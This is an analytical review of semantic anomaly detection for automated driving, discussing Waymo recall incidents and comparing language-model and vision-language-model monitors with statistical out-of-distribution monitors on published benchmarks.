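A semantic shift, in the sense of a new object class, differs from a semantic anomaly, in which every object can have a known label. The distinction is less clear when a model relies on location. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* argues that a known object in an odd place then behaves like an unknown one, whereas it is not a corner case for a model that ignores location. For example, a detector that relies on traffic lights being above junctions may not recognise one on a truck. Perception has then failed, so the argument that assumes a correct detection no longer applies.

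Published levels of corner cases describe what is in front of the car. In the scheme of Breitenstein and colleagues, the closest match to a semantic anomaly is the contextual anomaly, such as a tree lying across the street. The tree is a contextual anomaly for any car, but a semantic anomaly only for a driving system it could mislead. A related scheme by Heidecker and colleagues, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), has separate rows for different sensors and adds levels for hardware and physical faults. For cameras, it places an animal at the object level, people on a billboard at the scene level, and a person breaking a traffic rule at the scenario level.

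ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers unsafe behaviour when no component has a fault. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) places semantic anomalies within the standard's scope. The standard uses "no fault" more broadly than Elhafsi and colleagues, who mean that each component's output is right. Under the standard, a detector that misses a pedestrian in a grey coat because it is not good enough, rather than because it has broken down, has no fault. The standard therefore covers many ordinary perception errors as well as semantic anomalies.

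### The billboard and the elephant

The billboard is a weaker example than the truck because the lights on the truck are real traffic lights, while a pictured stop sign is arguably not a stop sign and a pictured pedestrian is certainly not a pedestrian. When Elhafsi and colleagues counted the detector's errors, they excluded every episode with an anomaly to avoid deciding whether reporting a "stop sign" on a billboard was an error.

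They also count an elephant in the next lane as a semantic anomaly, along with an aeroplane, a boat, a robot and a train. Their detector was trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that includes elephants, so the elephant was a familiar object in an unfamiliar place. For a detector trained only on street scenes, it would be a new class. The elephant need not mislead the car, since a system that reports "large obstacle" and keeps its distance has responded correctly without identifying the animal.

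### Flooded roads, school buses and fire hoses

Incidents with robotaxis are harder to classify, partly because outsiders rarely know what the software detected. The flooded-road case is unusually well documented. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, Waymo stated that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), which draws on the San Antonio Express-News, adds that Salado Creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in San Antonio on 4 April.

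Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported in May that a full remedy was still under development. The interim measure narrows the operational design domain (ODD) so that the cars avoid floods they would otherwise have to recognize.

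By Waymo's account, the car's perception system detected the danger, but the car responded inadequately. This resembles the truck case, except that water on a road is not really an odd combination of familiar objects. Its depth is also hard to see. The car may have perceived the water correctly but underestimated the danger, or it may never have had a good estimate of the depth, in which case the failure was partly one of perception.

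Waymo's cars had a longer series of incidents with school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. Waymo's engineers, investigating a rise in such events, found a cause in a software release of 20 August 2025, which had changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also submitted by Waymo, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove on to get out of the way. Waymo finished updating 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025, and knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

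In another incident, on the clear, dry morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

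In the autumn, the software could misjudge the car's position in the scene. In January, the car sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. The software may also have had trouble recognizing the signals. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district had reviewed data on "various light patterns and conditions".

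Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The rate may still have fallen, because the August software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

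A school bus with flashing lights fits the definition by Elhafsi and colleagues badly, because it is common on school mornings and involves no unusual combination of elements. Yet the autumn failure was clearly semantic, because the car stopped for the bus but then misinterpreted the reason to stay stopped.

The evidence on fire hoses is thinner. Adejumo and colleagues cite a 2023 NPR report of San Francisco fire crews complaining of repeated interference by driverless cars. They also describe a scenario, which they say is derived from a documented incident, in which a car mistakes a charged hose (one full of pressurised water) for debris and drives over it. The mistake is part of their scenario, not a finding about a particular car. If it is accurate, the detector gave the hose the wrong class, which is a perception error. If a car instead recognised the hose and judged it low enough to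 cross, the failure is semantic. CBS News' *Waymo looking into vehicles driving over fireworks in San Francisco* reports that two Waymos drove over fireworks in July 2026 and that one of the cars caught fire. It is also unclear whether those were perception or semantic failures.

Even a manufacturer may not separate the two kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its vehicles drove at speed into freeway construction zones because they prioritised hazards wrongly "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. A November 2026 case is a clearer parallel with the officer's raised palm. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

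### When the anomaly belongs to a scene and an action

In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues defined a semantic behavioural anomaly as a mismatch between the action a scene requires and the action the car carries out. The definition leaves aside what is to blame for the mismatch. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard is an anomaly, because the car should drive past it. Driving on when a charged hose lies across the lane is also an anomaly.

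They write the required action as e, which can be Continue, Slow, Stop or Wait. The observed motion c can be continued, slowed, stopped, waited or moved off. The car's behaviour is anomalous if c is not in M(e), the set of motions compatible with e:

- M(Continue) = M(Slow) = {continued, slowed}
- M(Stop) = {stopped, waited}
- M(Wait) = {waited}

The table applies this rule to the cases above, with a plausible required action for each.

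| Scene | Required action | Observed motion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | Continue | Stopped | Anomaly |
| Stop sign on a billboard | Continue | Continued | Normal |
| Charged fire hose across the lane | Stop | Continued | Anomaly |
| Flooded road | Stop | Slowed | Anomaly |
| School bus with its stop arm out | Wait | Moved off | Anomaly |
| School bus after its signals go off | Continue | Moved off | Anomaly |

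The definition covers the school bus case even though the scene is ordinary, and the flood case whether perception or planning was at fault. It also suits end-to-end networks, because it needs only the scene and the car's motion. Adejumo and colleagues used it as the basis for a collection of 112 scenarios, 42 of them derived from documented incidents, and gave each scenario both a right and a wrong action.

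The last row of the table shows a mistake in the rule. "Moved off" is compatible with none of the required actions, so a car that waits properly and then leaves at the right moment still counts as anomalous. This may matter little in the test clips, most of which last five seconds, but a robotaxi moves off hundreds of times a day. The rule also treats Continue and Slow as interchangeable, so a car that brakes from 100 to 40 km/h for a billboard counts as normal.

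A more basic problem is that the definition covers almost any bad driving. A car that fails to detect the pedestrian in the grey coat continues where the scene requires it to stop, although the failure has nothing to do with context. To keep their scenarios semantic, Adejumo and colleagues also require each one to move a familiar object, or something that looks like it, out of its usual setting. That brings back the question of what counts as unusual, and a school bus at a bus stop is in its usual setting.

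Someone also has to determine what the scene requires. In the collection, the scenario's authors decide. On the road, a vision-language model (VLM) would have to infer it, and Adejumo and colleagues report 83% correct verdicts on generated clips. Even a person can get an easy case wrong, as the remote assistant in Austin did. A correct action can also be accidental. If a car brakes for a billboard just as a child runs into the road, the verdict is "normal", even though the car will brake for the next billboard too.

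The two definitions also differ in when a monitor can apply them. A monitor can detect a mismatch with the executed action only once the car has begun to act, which in San Antonio would have meant driving into the water. To warn earlier, it would have to compare the scene with the planned path, which Adejumo and colleagues have not tested. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a compromise by defining normal behaviour through constraints that depend on the road layout, traffic rules and route, such as the requirement that traffic-light states make sense for the junction. A monitor could check such a constraint before the car reacts to the lights on the truck. Elhafsi and colleagues' definition also allows a warning as soon as the truck comes into view, but it will produce warnings about scenes that the car would have handled correctly too.

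## How language-model detectors work and where they err

The language model in the 2023 detector accepted only text, so Elhafsi and colleagues first converted each camera image into a text description. Later designs pass the image directly to a vision-language model (VLM), and the most recent one also uses the vehicle's motion.

### Describe the scene, then question each object

The 2023 system passes an image twice a second to OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary object detector, which searches for a supplied list of phrases rather than a fixed set of labels. OWL-ViT computes embeddings for the phrases and for parts of the image, and reports an object where the two match. Elhafsi and colleagues built their list by pairing objects with descriptions such as "near the road" or "on the bridge". The designer can add any phrase, but the detector won't find anything that isn't on the list.

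The detected phrases go into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model. The prompt tells the model to serve as a fault monitor for a self-driving car and find anything that could make the car act unsafely, unpredictably or illegally. In the worked example that follows, the car observes a cyclist, another car and a pedestrian with a bright green balloon. The same four questions apply to each object, and the table summarizes the published answers.

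| Question | Cyclist on the sidewalk | Car on the road | Pedestrian with a green balloon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it common? | Yes | Yes | Yes, people may carry all sorts of things |
| Can it influence the vehicle? | No | Yes, the vehicle must avoid it | Yes, the balloon could pass for a green light |
| Can the vehicle drive safely near it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it cause an unsafe manoeuvre? | No | No | Yes, the vehicle may go when it should stop |
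| Verdict | Normal | Normal | Anomaly |

The balloon makes the whole scene an anomaly. The prompt ends with the list of objects from the current image, and the language model goes through them following the same pattern.

The language-model detector classes the balloon as a common object but still flags it because the car might mistake it for something else. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor does not check for that kind of mistake.

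The model evaluates each item on the list separately, so it considers a relation between two objects only if a single phrase expresses it. "Truck" and "traffic light" will probably pass as separate items, but "truck carrying a traffic light" should be flagged. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary objects and its errors are independent, a list of ten ordinary objects will produce at least one false alarm about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

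### Ask a vision-language model, all at once or in layers

With a VLM, a developer can supply the image instead of the list and ask, "Is this traffic scene anomalous? Yes or No." In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues used this question as a baseline for their October 2025 system, SAVANT.

SAVANT queries the VLM five times. In each of the first four queries, the VLM describes one layer of the scene: the street (shape, surface and markings), the infrastructure (signs, signals and barriers), the movable objects (vehicles and people) or the environment (weather and light). In the fifth, it receives the image again with all four descriptions, checks each layer for anomalies and how the layers fit together, and gives a verdict with a reason. For the truck carrying traffic lights, signals should appear in one description and a truck in another, so the model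 should find the mismatch when it compares them.

SAVANT's layers come from a six-layer model of urban traffic. Brusnicki and colleagues dropped the layer for temporal modifications because VLMs had processed temporal information poorly in the team's earlier experiments. SAVANT therefore evaluates still images, and it could not determine whether a car that had stopped for a school bus was about to start moving. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* instead gives the VLM a short sequence of video frames with a fixed prompt.

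The test images came from CODA, a public collection of 9,640 real driving images chosen for their unusual content. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google VLM, drafted descriptions and verdicts for the images, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of these. Brusnicki and colleagues set aside 1,020 of those for testing, half of them anomalous. The table shows how Gemini 2.0 Flash performed with different methods. Because the test set is balanced, the false-positive rates follow from the accuracy and recall (the true-positive rate).

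| Method | Queries | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about the image | 1 | 73% | 62% | 16% |
| Free description, then image | 2 | 77% | 66% | 12% |
| Image with instructions to check four layers | 1 | 78% | 94% | 38% |
| Four layer descriptions, no image at the end | 5 | 77% | 92% | 38% |
| Full SAVANT | 5 | 85% | 90% | 20% |
| Full SAVANT with optimised prompts | 5 | 88% | 90% | 14% |

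Telling the model to check four layers raised recall by 32 points but more than doubled the false alarms, which means much of the gain came from flagging more images overall. The full system kept nearly all the recall and removed about four fifths of the extra false alarms. Software that searches for better prompt wording removed the rest.

The comparison somewhat favours SAVANT, because Gemini drafted the labels and was then tested against them. Whenever a reviewer left a doubtful draft unchanged, the label agreed with Gemini. The results for Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, avoid part of this problem. With the optimised prompts, the largest version's recall rose from 64% to 84%, while its false positives rose from 14% to 20%. The smallest version gained little, with an accuracy of 50% with the plain question, 45% with full SAVANT and 59% with optimised prompts.

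A balanced test set also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on the road. If one image in 1,000 were anomalous, then among 100,000 images the best Gemini version would flag 90 of the 100 anomalies and about 14,000 normal images, so roughly one alarm in 156 would be real. Ordinary streets may cause fewer false alarms than the normal images in CODA, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall far below 14% before most alarms were real.

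Brusnicki and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on their labelled images to give a verdict in one query. It reached 93.8% accuracy and 90.8% recall, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. It took 0.08 seconds per image, while Gemini with all five queries took 17.8 seconds, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to cover nearly 200 metres.

### Predict the required action, then compare it with the motion

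The 2026 monitor by Adejumo and colleagues gives part of a video to a VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, which predicts whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then checks the prediction against what the car did, using the compatibility rule described above.

The VLM receives only the first 2.5 seconds of a typical five-second clip, because footage of the car braking might lead it to conclude that braking was right. The prompt also contains an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them, which Adejumo and colleagues call a depiction guard. For the second stage, software estimates the car's speed and heading five times a second and turns the estimates into a sentence.

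In one example, a car approaches a billboard above a fast road that shows a red octagon with the word STOP. The VLM infers that a real stop sign would not hang there and predicts "Continue". According to the sentence describing its motion, the car slowed from about 45 mph to a complete stop. "Stopped" is incompatible with "Continue", so the verdict is an anomaly.

The test used 235 computer-generated clips from 15 families of scenarios, 110 of them anomalous. The two-stage monitor classified 83.0% of clips correctly, compared with 74.5% for a baseline in which the same VLM judged the video in one step. The monitor missed 25 anomalies and the baseline missed 51, for recalls of 0.773 and 0.536. However, the monitor raised more false alarms on the 125 normal clips, 15 compared with the baseline's 9.

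Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage, where the VLM predicts an action. When that prediction was acceptable, the comparison gave the right verdict in 180 of 181 cases, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rule. With the rule in place, the monitor was also more accurate when it received the motion as a sentence (right on 67 of 80 clips) than as raw numbers (54 of 80).

A variant in which people marked the decision time in each clip did about as well overall, with 193 correct verdicts against 195. It was much better at catching needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard (65 of 70, a recall of 0.929), than missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose (19 of 40, a recall of 0.475).

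This design catches needless reactions more easily than missed hazards. A model that always predicted "Continue" would flag every needless stop without interpreting the scene, but it would miss every hazard the car drove into. To catch a missed hazard, the VLM has to recognise something that looks harmless or unfamiliar, possibly the same thing the driving system failed to recognise. The depiction guard may make this harder by making the VLM more likely to dismiss odd-looking things as pictures, though Adejumo and colleagues did not test its effect on each type of failure. One family of scenes, with a road mural, accounted for 21 of the variant's 42 errors, so it may also have distorted the results.

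Missed hazards matter more than needless stops because the harm is usually worse and harder to undo. A car that stops needlessly may be hit from behind, which can be deadly on a motorway, but often it just blocks a lane until a remote operator sends it on. A car standing still on an open road is also easy to notice, whereas one that drives into floodwater or past children leaving a school bus may give no sign of trouble until the damage is done. The Waymo recalls for flooding, school buses and construction zones all concerned hazards that the cars detected, or should have detected, and did not respond to properly. If 80% of the anomalies on the road were missed hazards, the variant's overall recall would fall from 0.764 to about 0.57.

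Adejumo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. None of the footage is real, though documented incidents inspired some of it. They chose the depiction guard from more than 30 wordings by trying them on the same 235 clips, and it accounts for 12 percentage points of the baseline's 74.5%. The two-stage monitor differs from the baseline in its motion data, its rule and its use of two separate steps, so the test does not show which of these helped. The annotated variant took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, so for now the method suits reviewing recordings.

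They also trained the first stage on some of their clips. It scored 93.6% when the test clips were variants of scenarios in the training set, but at most 73.6% on groups of scenes that were not in the training set, worse than with no training. This is a reason for caution about SAVANT's 93.8%, since its training and test images came from the same collection.

### Tests on documented failures and driving video

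Loukas and colleagues applied the describe-then-reason design to images of their twelve documented failures. They used OWL-ViT for the descriptions and compared four language models: Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Nemotron 70B, which is NVIDIA's version of a larger Llama. Each model classified the scene as normal or anomalous and gave its confidence.

All 48 published answers are "anomaly", but their confidences range from 5% to 95%. For the truck carrying traffic lights, Mixtral and Llama gave 85%, Qwen 60% and Nemotron 18%. For a car with a picture of cyclists on its rear, Llama gave 90% and the others 10% or less. If an alarm required a confidence above 50%, Llama would have caught eleven of the twelve failures, Mixtral ten, Nemotron nine and Qwen eight. The biggest model did not do best, and with only twelve cases the ranking could easily change.

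The test was easier than it looks because Loukas and colleagues wrote the detector's list of anomalous phrases, including "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", from the same twelve cases used to test it. A car on the road would not have a matching phrase for a failure nobody had seen before. The test also contained no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have scored perfectly. The test does show that language models can disagree widely about the same description, even when it already names the problem.

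Tests on real driving video are scarcer. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) uses Nexar dashcam footage and covers safety-critical driving events in general, not only semantic anomalies. Without further training, VLMs such as NVIDIA's CR1 did poorly on rare events and were heavily biased towards the answer "Normal Driving". Training on such footage improved results substantially. The paper does not test a system in which the model's output affects the driving.

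Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026), in *SENSE-VAD*, found the opposite bias. Their 108 clips, mostly from simulators and only six of them real, show anomalies that depend on how people relate to each other, such as a child running away from a guardian. The researchers took five frames from each test video and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, "Is there any dangerous or unusual situation in this scene that requires immediate attention?" The model answered yes for all 220 anomalous frames and all 80 normal ones. When they asked what the car should do, its answers flagged an anomaly in 64% of anomalous frames and 81% of normal ones.

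The results suggest that untrained VLMs can have a strong default answer, and that its direction depends on the model and the question. High recall is therefore weak evidence of a good detector unless the same test also reports false alarms. Four questions to one small model are not enough to support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that better prompts alone cannot solve the problem. A single frame may also fail to show whether a child is running away from an adult or towards one.

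They also tested eleven video anomaly detectors, six of which use language models or VLMs. Those six had AUROCs between 39.6% and 50.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the other five reached only 57.2%. The labels may have lowered the scores, because in most clips they mark every frame from the start of the event to the end of the clip as anomalous, even if the child has left the picture.

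### Errors in the description

A language model can reason well and still give the wrong verdict if the scene description it receives is wrong. In the 2023 simulation, OWL-ViT labeled an ordinary stop sign as an "image of a stop sign on a billboard". Elhafsi and colleagues suspect that the lighting made the background look flat. The language model then raised a false alarm, though an alarm would have been correct if the description had been true.

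A description can also be accurate but ambiguous. The phrase "house on the sidewalk" meant a house beside the sidewalk, but the language model interpreted it as a house standing on the sidewalk and blocking the road. The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested include LAVAD, which uses a language model to score written captions of video frames. Its AUROC was 45.5%, which they attribute to captions that omit how the people in the scene relate to each other.

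Elhafsi and colleagues measured the effect of the detector's mistakes by replacing its output with perfect descriptions from the simulator. False positives fell from 22% to 8%, and the share of anomalies the monitor caught rose from 92% to 100%. So about two thirds of the false alarms came from errors in the descriptions. The remaining 8% false-positive rate came from the reasoning, and would produce 576 false alarms an hour at two checks a second.

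No real car has perfect descriptions of the scene, so Elhafsi and colleagues proposed giving the image itself to a multimodal model. SAVANT allows a test of this idea because one version makes its final judgement from the text alone and another also uses the image. With Gemini, adding the image cut false positives from 38% to 20% and barely changed recall. With the largest Qwen model, false positives fell from 26% to 18%, but recall also fell, from 84% to 78%. How much the image helps therefore depends on the model, and Brusnicki and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that combining text and image was better in every configuration.

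### Errors in the reasoning

The language model can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct description of the scene. In one simulated scene, the description correctly included an image of a stop sign on a billboard, but the model classified it as normal because "the autonomous vehicle should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". The monitor was supposed to catch this same mistake in the car. In another scene, the model flagged a "building by the road" because it might block the view, though it had classified similar buildings in other images as normal.

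When Elhafsi and colleagues changed the order of the objects in these two lists, both verdicts flipped. The order of a detector's output is unrelated to danger, so a verdict that depends on it is partly arbitrary. They suggest calibrating the monitor's output but do not test a method. Another option is to ask the question several times and take the majority answer. Adejumo and colleagues tried this with three predictions of the required action per clip and got 66 of 80 verdicts right, compared with 68 from a single prediction. They did not vary the order of anything, so shuffling the list before each prediction might work better, though voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

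Another remedy is to filter a monitor's output over time, since a real hazard usually lasts for many frames. *LSRE* (2025) describes a classifier for semantic risk that gave false alarms on 8.29% of frames in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A filter over time reduced this to 0.98%. The filter uses hysteresis, so switching the alarm on takes stronger evidence than keeping it on. The same method should suppress brief errors in a language model's verdicts, though it would also delay warnings. A monitor that takes several seconds per verdict produces few verdicts to filter before the car reaches the hazard.

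Elhafsi and colleagues also noticed that the language model's explanations often closely followed the worked example in its prompt and added little about the scene in front of the car. That example, which involves a green balloon, teaches the model to look for things that resemble traffic signals. This suits a test with pictures of stop signs and traffic lights on trucks, but is less obviously useful for a flooded road.

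Removing the example made the answers more inventive but also less relevant and less reliable. In an experiment with a robot arm, Elhafsi and colleagues used a fixed template without worked examples that required the model to compare each object's shape and colour with those of the blocks and bowls. The model flagged 86% of the distracting objects that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of those that didn't. This suggests that a template can keep the answers on topic without an example. But they did not test the two kinds of prompt on the same scenes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

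### No knowledge of the particular vehicle

Whether a scene is dangerous depends on what the car can do. A police officer directing traffic is routine for a car that can interpret hand signals, but a car that can't may stop and stay stopped. When Loukas and colleagues described such an officer to four models, two reported more than 80% confidence that the scene was anomalous and two reported 10% or less. Either answer could be right, because the prompt contained no information on whether the car could interpret hand signals.

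In the 250 robot-arm trials with an object that resembled a block or bowl, the language model raised an alarm in 83% of the trials where the arm failed and 90% of those where it succeeded. Its alarms therefore gave no useful warning of failure. A human judge flagged all 250 objects as potentially confusing, so the model's judgement was close to a person's. But neither judgement reflected which objects would actually confuse this arm, or that the arm often failed for reasons unrelated to the object.

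Designers can describe the vehicle's abilities in the prompt, but someone has to do this for every system and revise the description after every software update. Elhafsi and colleagues propose training the language model on data from the particular system, or connecting it more closely to the system's state and actions. The monitor by Adejumo and colleagues partly takes the second approach. It checks whether the car stopped, so it doesn't require information about whether the car can interpret an officer's palm. Its higher accuracy is consistent with a benefit from this approach, but Adejumo and colleagues have not yet tested that properly by showing the monitor the same scene with different vehicle motions and checking whether its verdict changes correctly.

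## Do the two kinds catch different failures, and what does pooling them gain?

The best evidence on how the two kinds of monitor overlap comes from a simulator experiment that Elhafsi and colleagues published in 2023. It ran a language-model detector and two non-semantic monitors on the same drives. The language model, text-davinci-003, is several generations old, so its scores do not measure what current models can do. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026.

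### The 2023 simulator experiment

Elhafsi and colleagues scripted 69 short drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty drives were ordinary, ten with working stop signs and ten with working traffic lights. In 16 drives a billboard or poster showed a stop sign, in 18 a truck carried a traffic light, and in 15 an out-of-place object, such as an elephant, was in the next lane.

The car had one forward camera and a simple planner that followed a route and obeyed signs and signals. The simulator supplied the positions of the map's own signs and lights, and the YOLOv8 object detector added any others it found. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, all the anomalies made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction or a motorway.

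Three monitors checked the camera images twice a second: the language model, SCOD and a Mahalanobis monitor. SCOD estimates how firmly the training data determine a detector's output. The Mahalanobis monitor used the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of the ordinary drives. Both were applied to a different detector, DETR, whose design suited them better. Elhafsi and colleagues set their thresholds so that 5% of the observations in the ordinary drives would raise an alarm. The language model gave a verdict directly, so it had no threshold.

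| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards (16) | Traffic lights on trucks (19) | Strange objects (15) | All 50 anomalies | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

The language model caught far more anomalies than the others but also raised many false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the false alarms came from the ten ordinary drives with traffic lights, where it flagged 46% of observations. When given perfect scene descriptions, it flagged 15%.

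Twelve of SCOD's 15 hits came from the trucks. The simulated truck was a Tesla Cybertruck, which the car's perception system often failed to detect, so this anomaly tended to come with a perception error. The Mahalanobis monitor did best on the strange objects, which look cartoonish next to the simulator's other scenery. Both overlaps therefore partly reflect the graphics. On a real road, a car would probably detect the truck, so SCOD might have no perception error to flag.

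In another test, Elhafsi and colleagues measured how often each monitor warned when the object detector drew a wrong box or misclassified an object. They used only the ordinary drives and loosened the thresholds of SCOD and the Mahalanobis monitor until the false-positive rate was roughly 50%.

| Monitor | Perception errors caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 9% | 42% |
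| SCOD | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 39% | 55% |

### Chance, thresholds and counting

A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag wrong and correct outputs equally often. Only SCOD detected perception errors better than chance. The language model and the Mahalanobis monitor both did worse than chance, warning less often when the detector was wrong than when it was right. The Mahalanobis monitor flagged 39% of wrong outputs and 55% of correct ones, which does not support Elhafsi and colleagues' claim that it has some ability to detect perception errors. The language model's false alarms clustered around ordinary traffic lights, and the detector may have made most of its mistakes elsewhere.

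SCOD caught 30% of semantic anomalies at a strict threshold and 80% of perception errors at a looser one. It would catch fewer than 80% of perception errors at the strict threshold, and more than 30% of semantic anomalies at the looser one.

The way of counting also favours the monitors. One alarm at any moment while an anomaly was in view counted as a hit for the whole interval, whereas each observation without an anomaly counted separately towards the false-positive rate. Suppose an anomaly stays in view for three seconds, or six observations. A monitor that raises alarms at random with probability f catches it with probability

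1 − (1 − f)⁶.

Random alarms at the language model's false-positive rate of 22% would catch 77% of such anomalies. They would catch 35% at SCOD's rate and 76% at the Mahalanobis monitor's, and both monitors caught fewer than that. Real false alarms come in clusters, which lowers these chance figures, and some anomalies may have been visible for less time, which would lower them further. Even so, the language model's 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks beside its 22% false-positive rate. Its result with perfect descriptions is stronger, because it caught 100% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 8%, and random alarms at that rate would catch only 39%.

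Later studies improve on parts of this experiment but don't repeat the comparison. Loukas and colleagues tested four newer language models but no non-semantic monitor. Adejumo and colleagues compared their monitor with another way of prompting the same vision-language model (VLM). *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* evaluates both FCDD, a statistical detector trained to separate damaged roads from clean ones, and a VLM called Cosmos-Reason1-7B. But it scores them on different metrics and omits a direct comparison, on the ground that they solve different problems.

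### Failures that neither kind explains

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested an autoencoder in the robot-arm experiment, and the language model was much better at recognising objects that might confuse the arm. The language model flagged 86% of the 250 objects that resembled a block or bowl, while the autoencoder flagged 51%. The language model also flagged fewer of the 250 objects that did not resemble either, at 16% compared with 24%.

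The results were different for predicting whether the arm would fail. It failed in 250 of the 500 trials, and the following table totals the published counts.

| Monitor | Failed trials flagged (of 250) | Successful trials flagged (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 130 (52%) | 125 (50%) |
| Autoencoder | 103 (41%) | 84 (34%) |

The language model's alarms were almost unrelated to failure, and the autoencoder's were only weakly related. If the two raised alarms independently, at least one would raise an alarm in 72% of the failures and 67% of the successes. Pooling such monitors adds false alarms without making the alarms much more informative.

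Many of these failures had no visible cause, as when the arm kept reaching for an empty part of the table. Neither a monitor for confusing objects nor one for unfamiliar images has anything to detect in such a trial. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore call for a more comprehensive study of how their detector could complement other out-of-distribution (OOD) methods better suited to these failures.

### The argument from complementarity

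Elhafsi and colleagues present their driving results as evidence that the two approaches complement each other. As a reason to fit both to a car and act on an alarm from either, the claim needs three premises:

1. Each kind of monitor catches failures that the other misses.
2. The two kinds do not tend to miss the same failures.
3. The pooled monitor raises few enough false alarms for the car to act on them.

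The data support the claim that each kind catches failures the other misses. The language model caught 46 semantic anomalies and SCOD caught 15, so SCOD missed at least 31 that the language model caught. By the same reasoning, at least 71% of the perception errors were caught by SCOD but missed by the language model. The loose threshold makes the 71% figure less useful in practice, but SCOD still did clearly better than chance.

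Whether the monitors tend to miss the same failures is unknown, because the published tables give totals and do not match up individual anomalies. The language model missed four of the 50. SCOD may have caught all four or none, so the share caught by at least one of them lies somewhere between 92% and 100%. If their misses were independent, it would be

1 − (0.08 × 0.70) ≈ 0.94.

If we assume independence only within each type of scene, the estimate rises to 96%, because three of the four misses involved trucks, which SCOD detected best.

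The premise about false alarms does not hold for these figures. The table shows each monitor alone and the two ways of pooling them, assuming independence for both hits and false alarms. The last column assumes two checks a second.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Semantic anomalies caught | False-positive rate | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 1,580 |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 500 |
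| Either | 94% | 27% | 1,980 |
| Both | 28% | 1.5% | 110 |

Accepting an alarm from either monitor raises the hit rate two percentage points above the language model's alone, but adds about 400 false alarms an hour. Requiring both to raise an alarm removes 93% of the language model's false alarms, but also 70% of its hits. These false-alarm figures assume that the two monitors' false alarms are independent. If they are not, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 22% to 29% when either alarm is enough, and as high as 7% when both are required.

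The tradeoff is worse for perception errors. At the loose thresholds, the "either" rule would catch 82% of the errors but also flag 69% of the correct outputs. Adding the language model to SCOD raises the share of errors caught by two percentage points and the false alarm rate by 23.

Small gains on each test don't by themselves count against pooling, since its purpose is to cover two kinds of failure. But to cover both, a pooled monitor must run SCOD at a threshold where it catches a useful share of perception errors, and the only such threshold in the experiment flagged 46% of the correct outputs.

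Newer models would lower the combined false-positive rate. The small model that Brusnicki and colleagues trained on labelled driving images had a false-positive rate of about 3%. If that rate held on the road, pooling the model with SCOD at 7% would give a combined rate of about 10%, or 700 false alarms an hour, most of them from SCOD.

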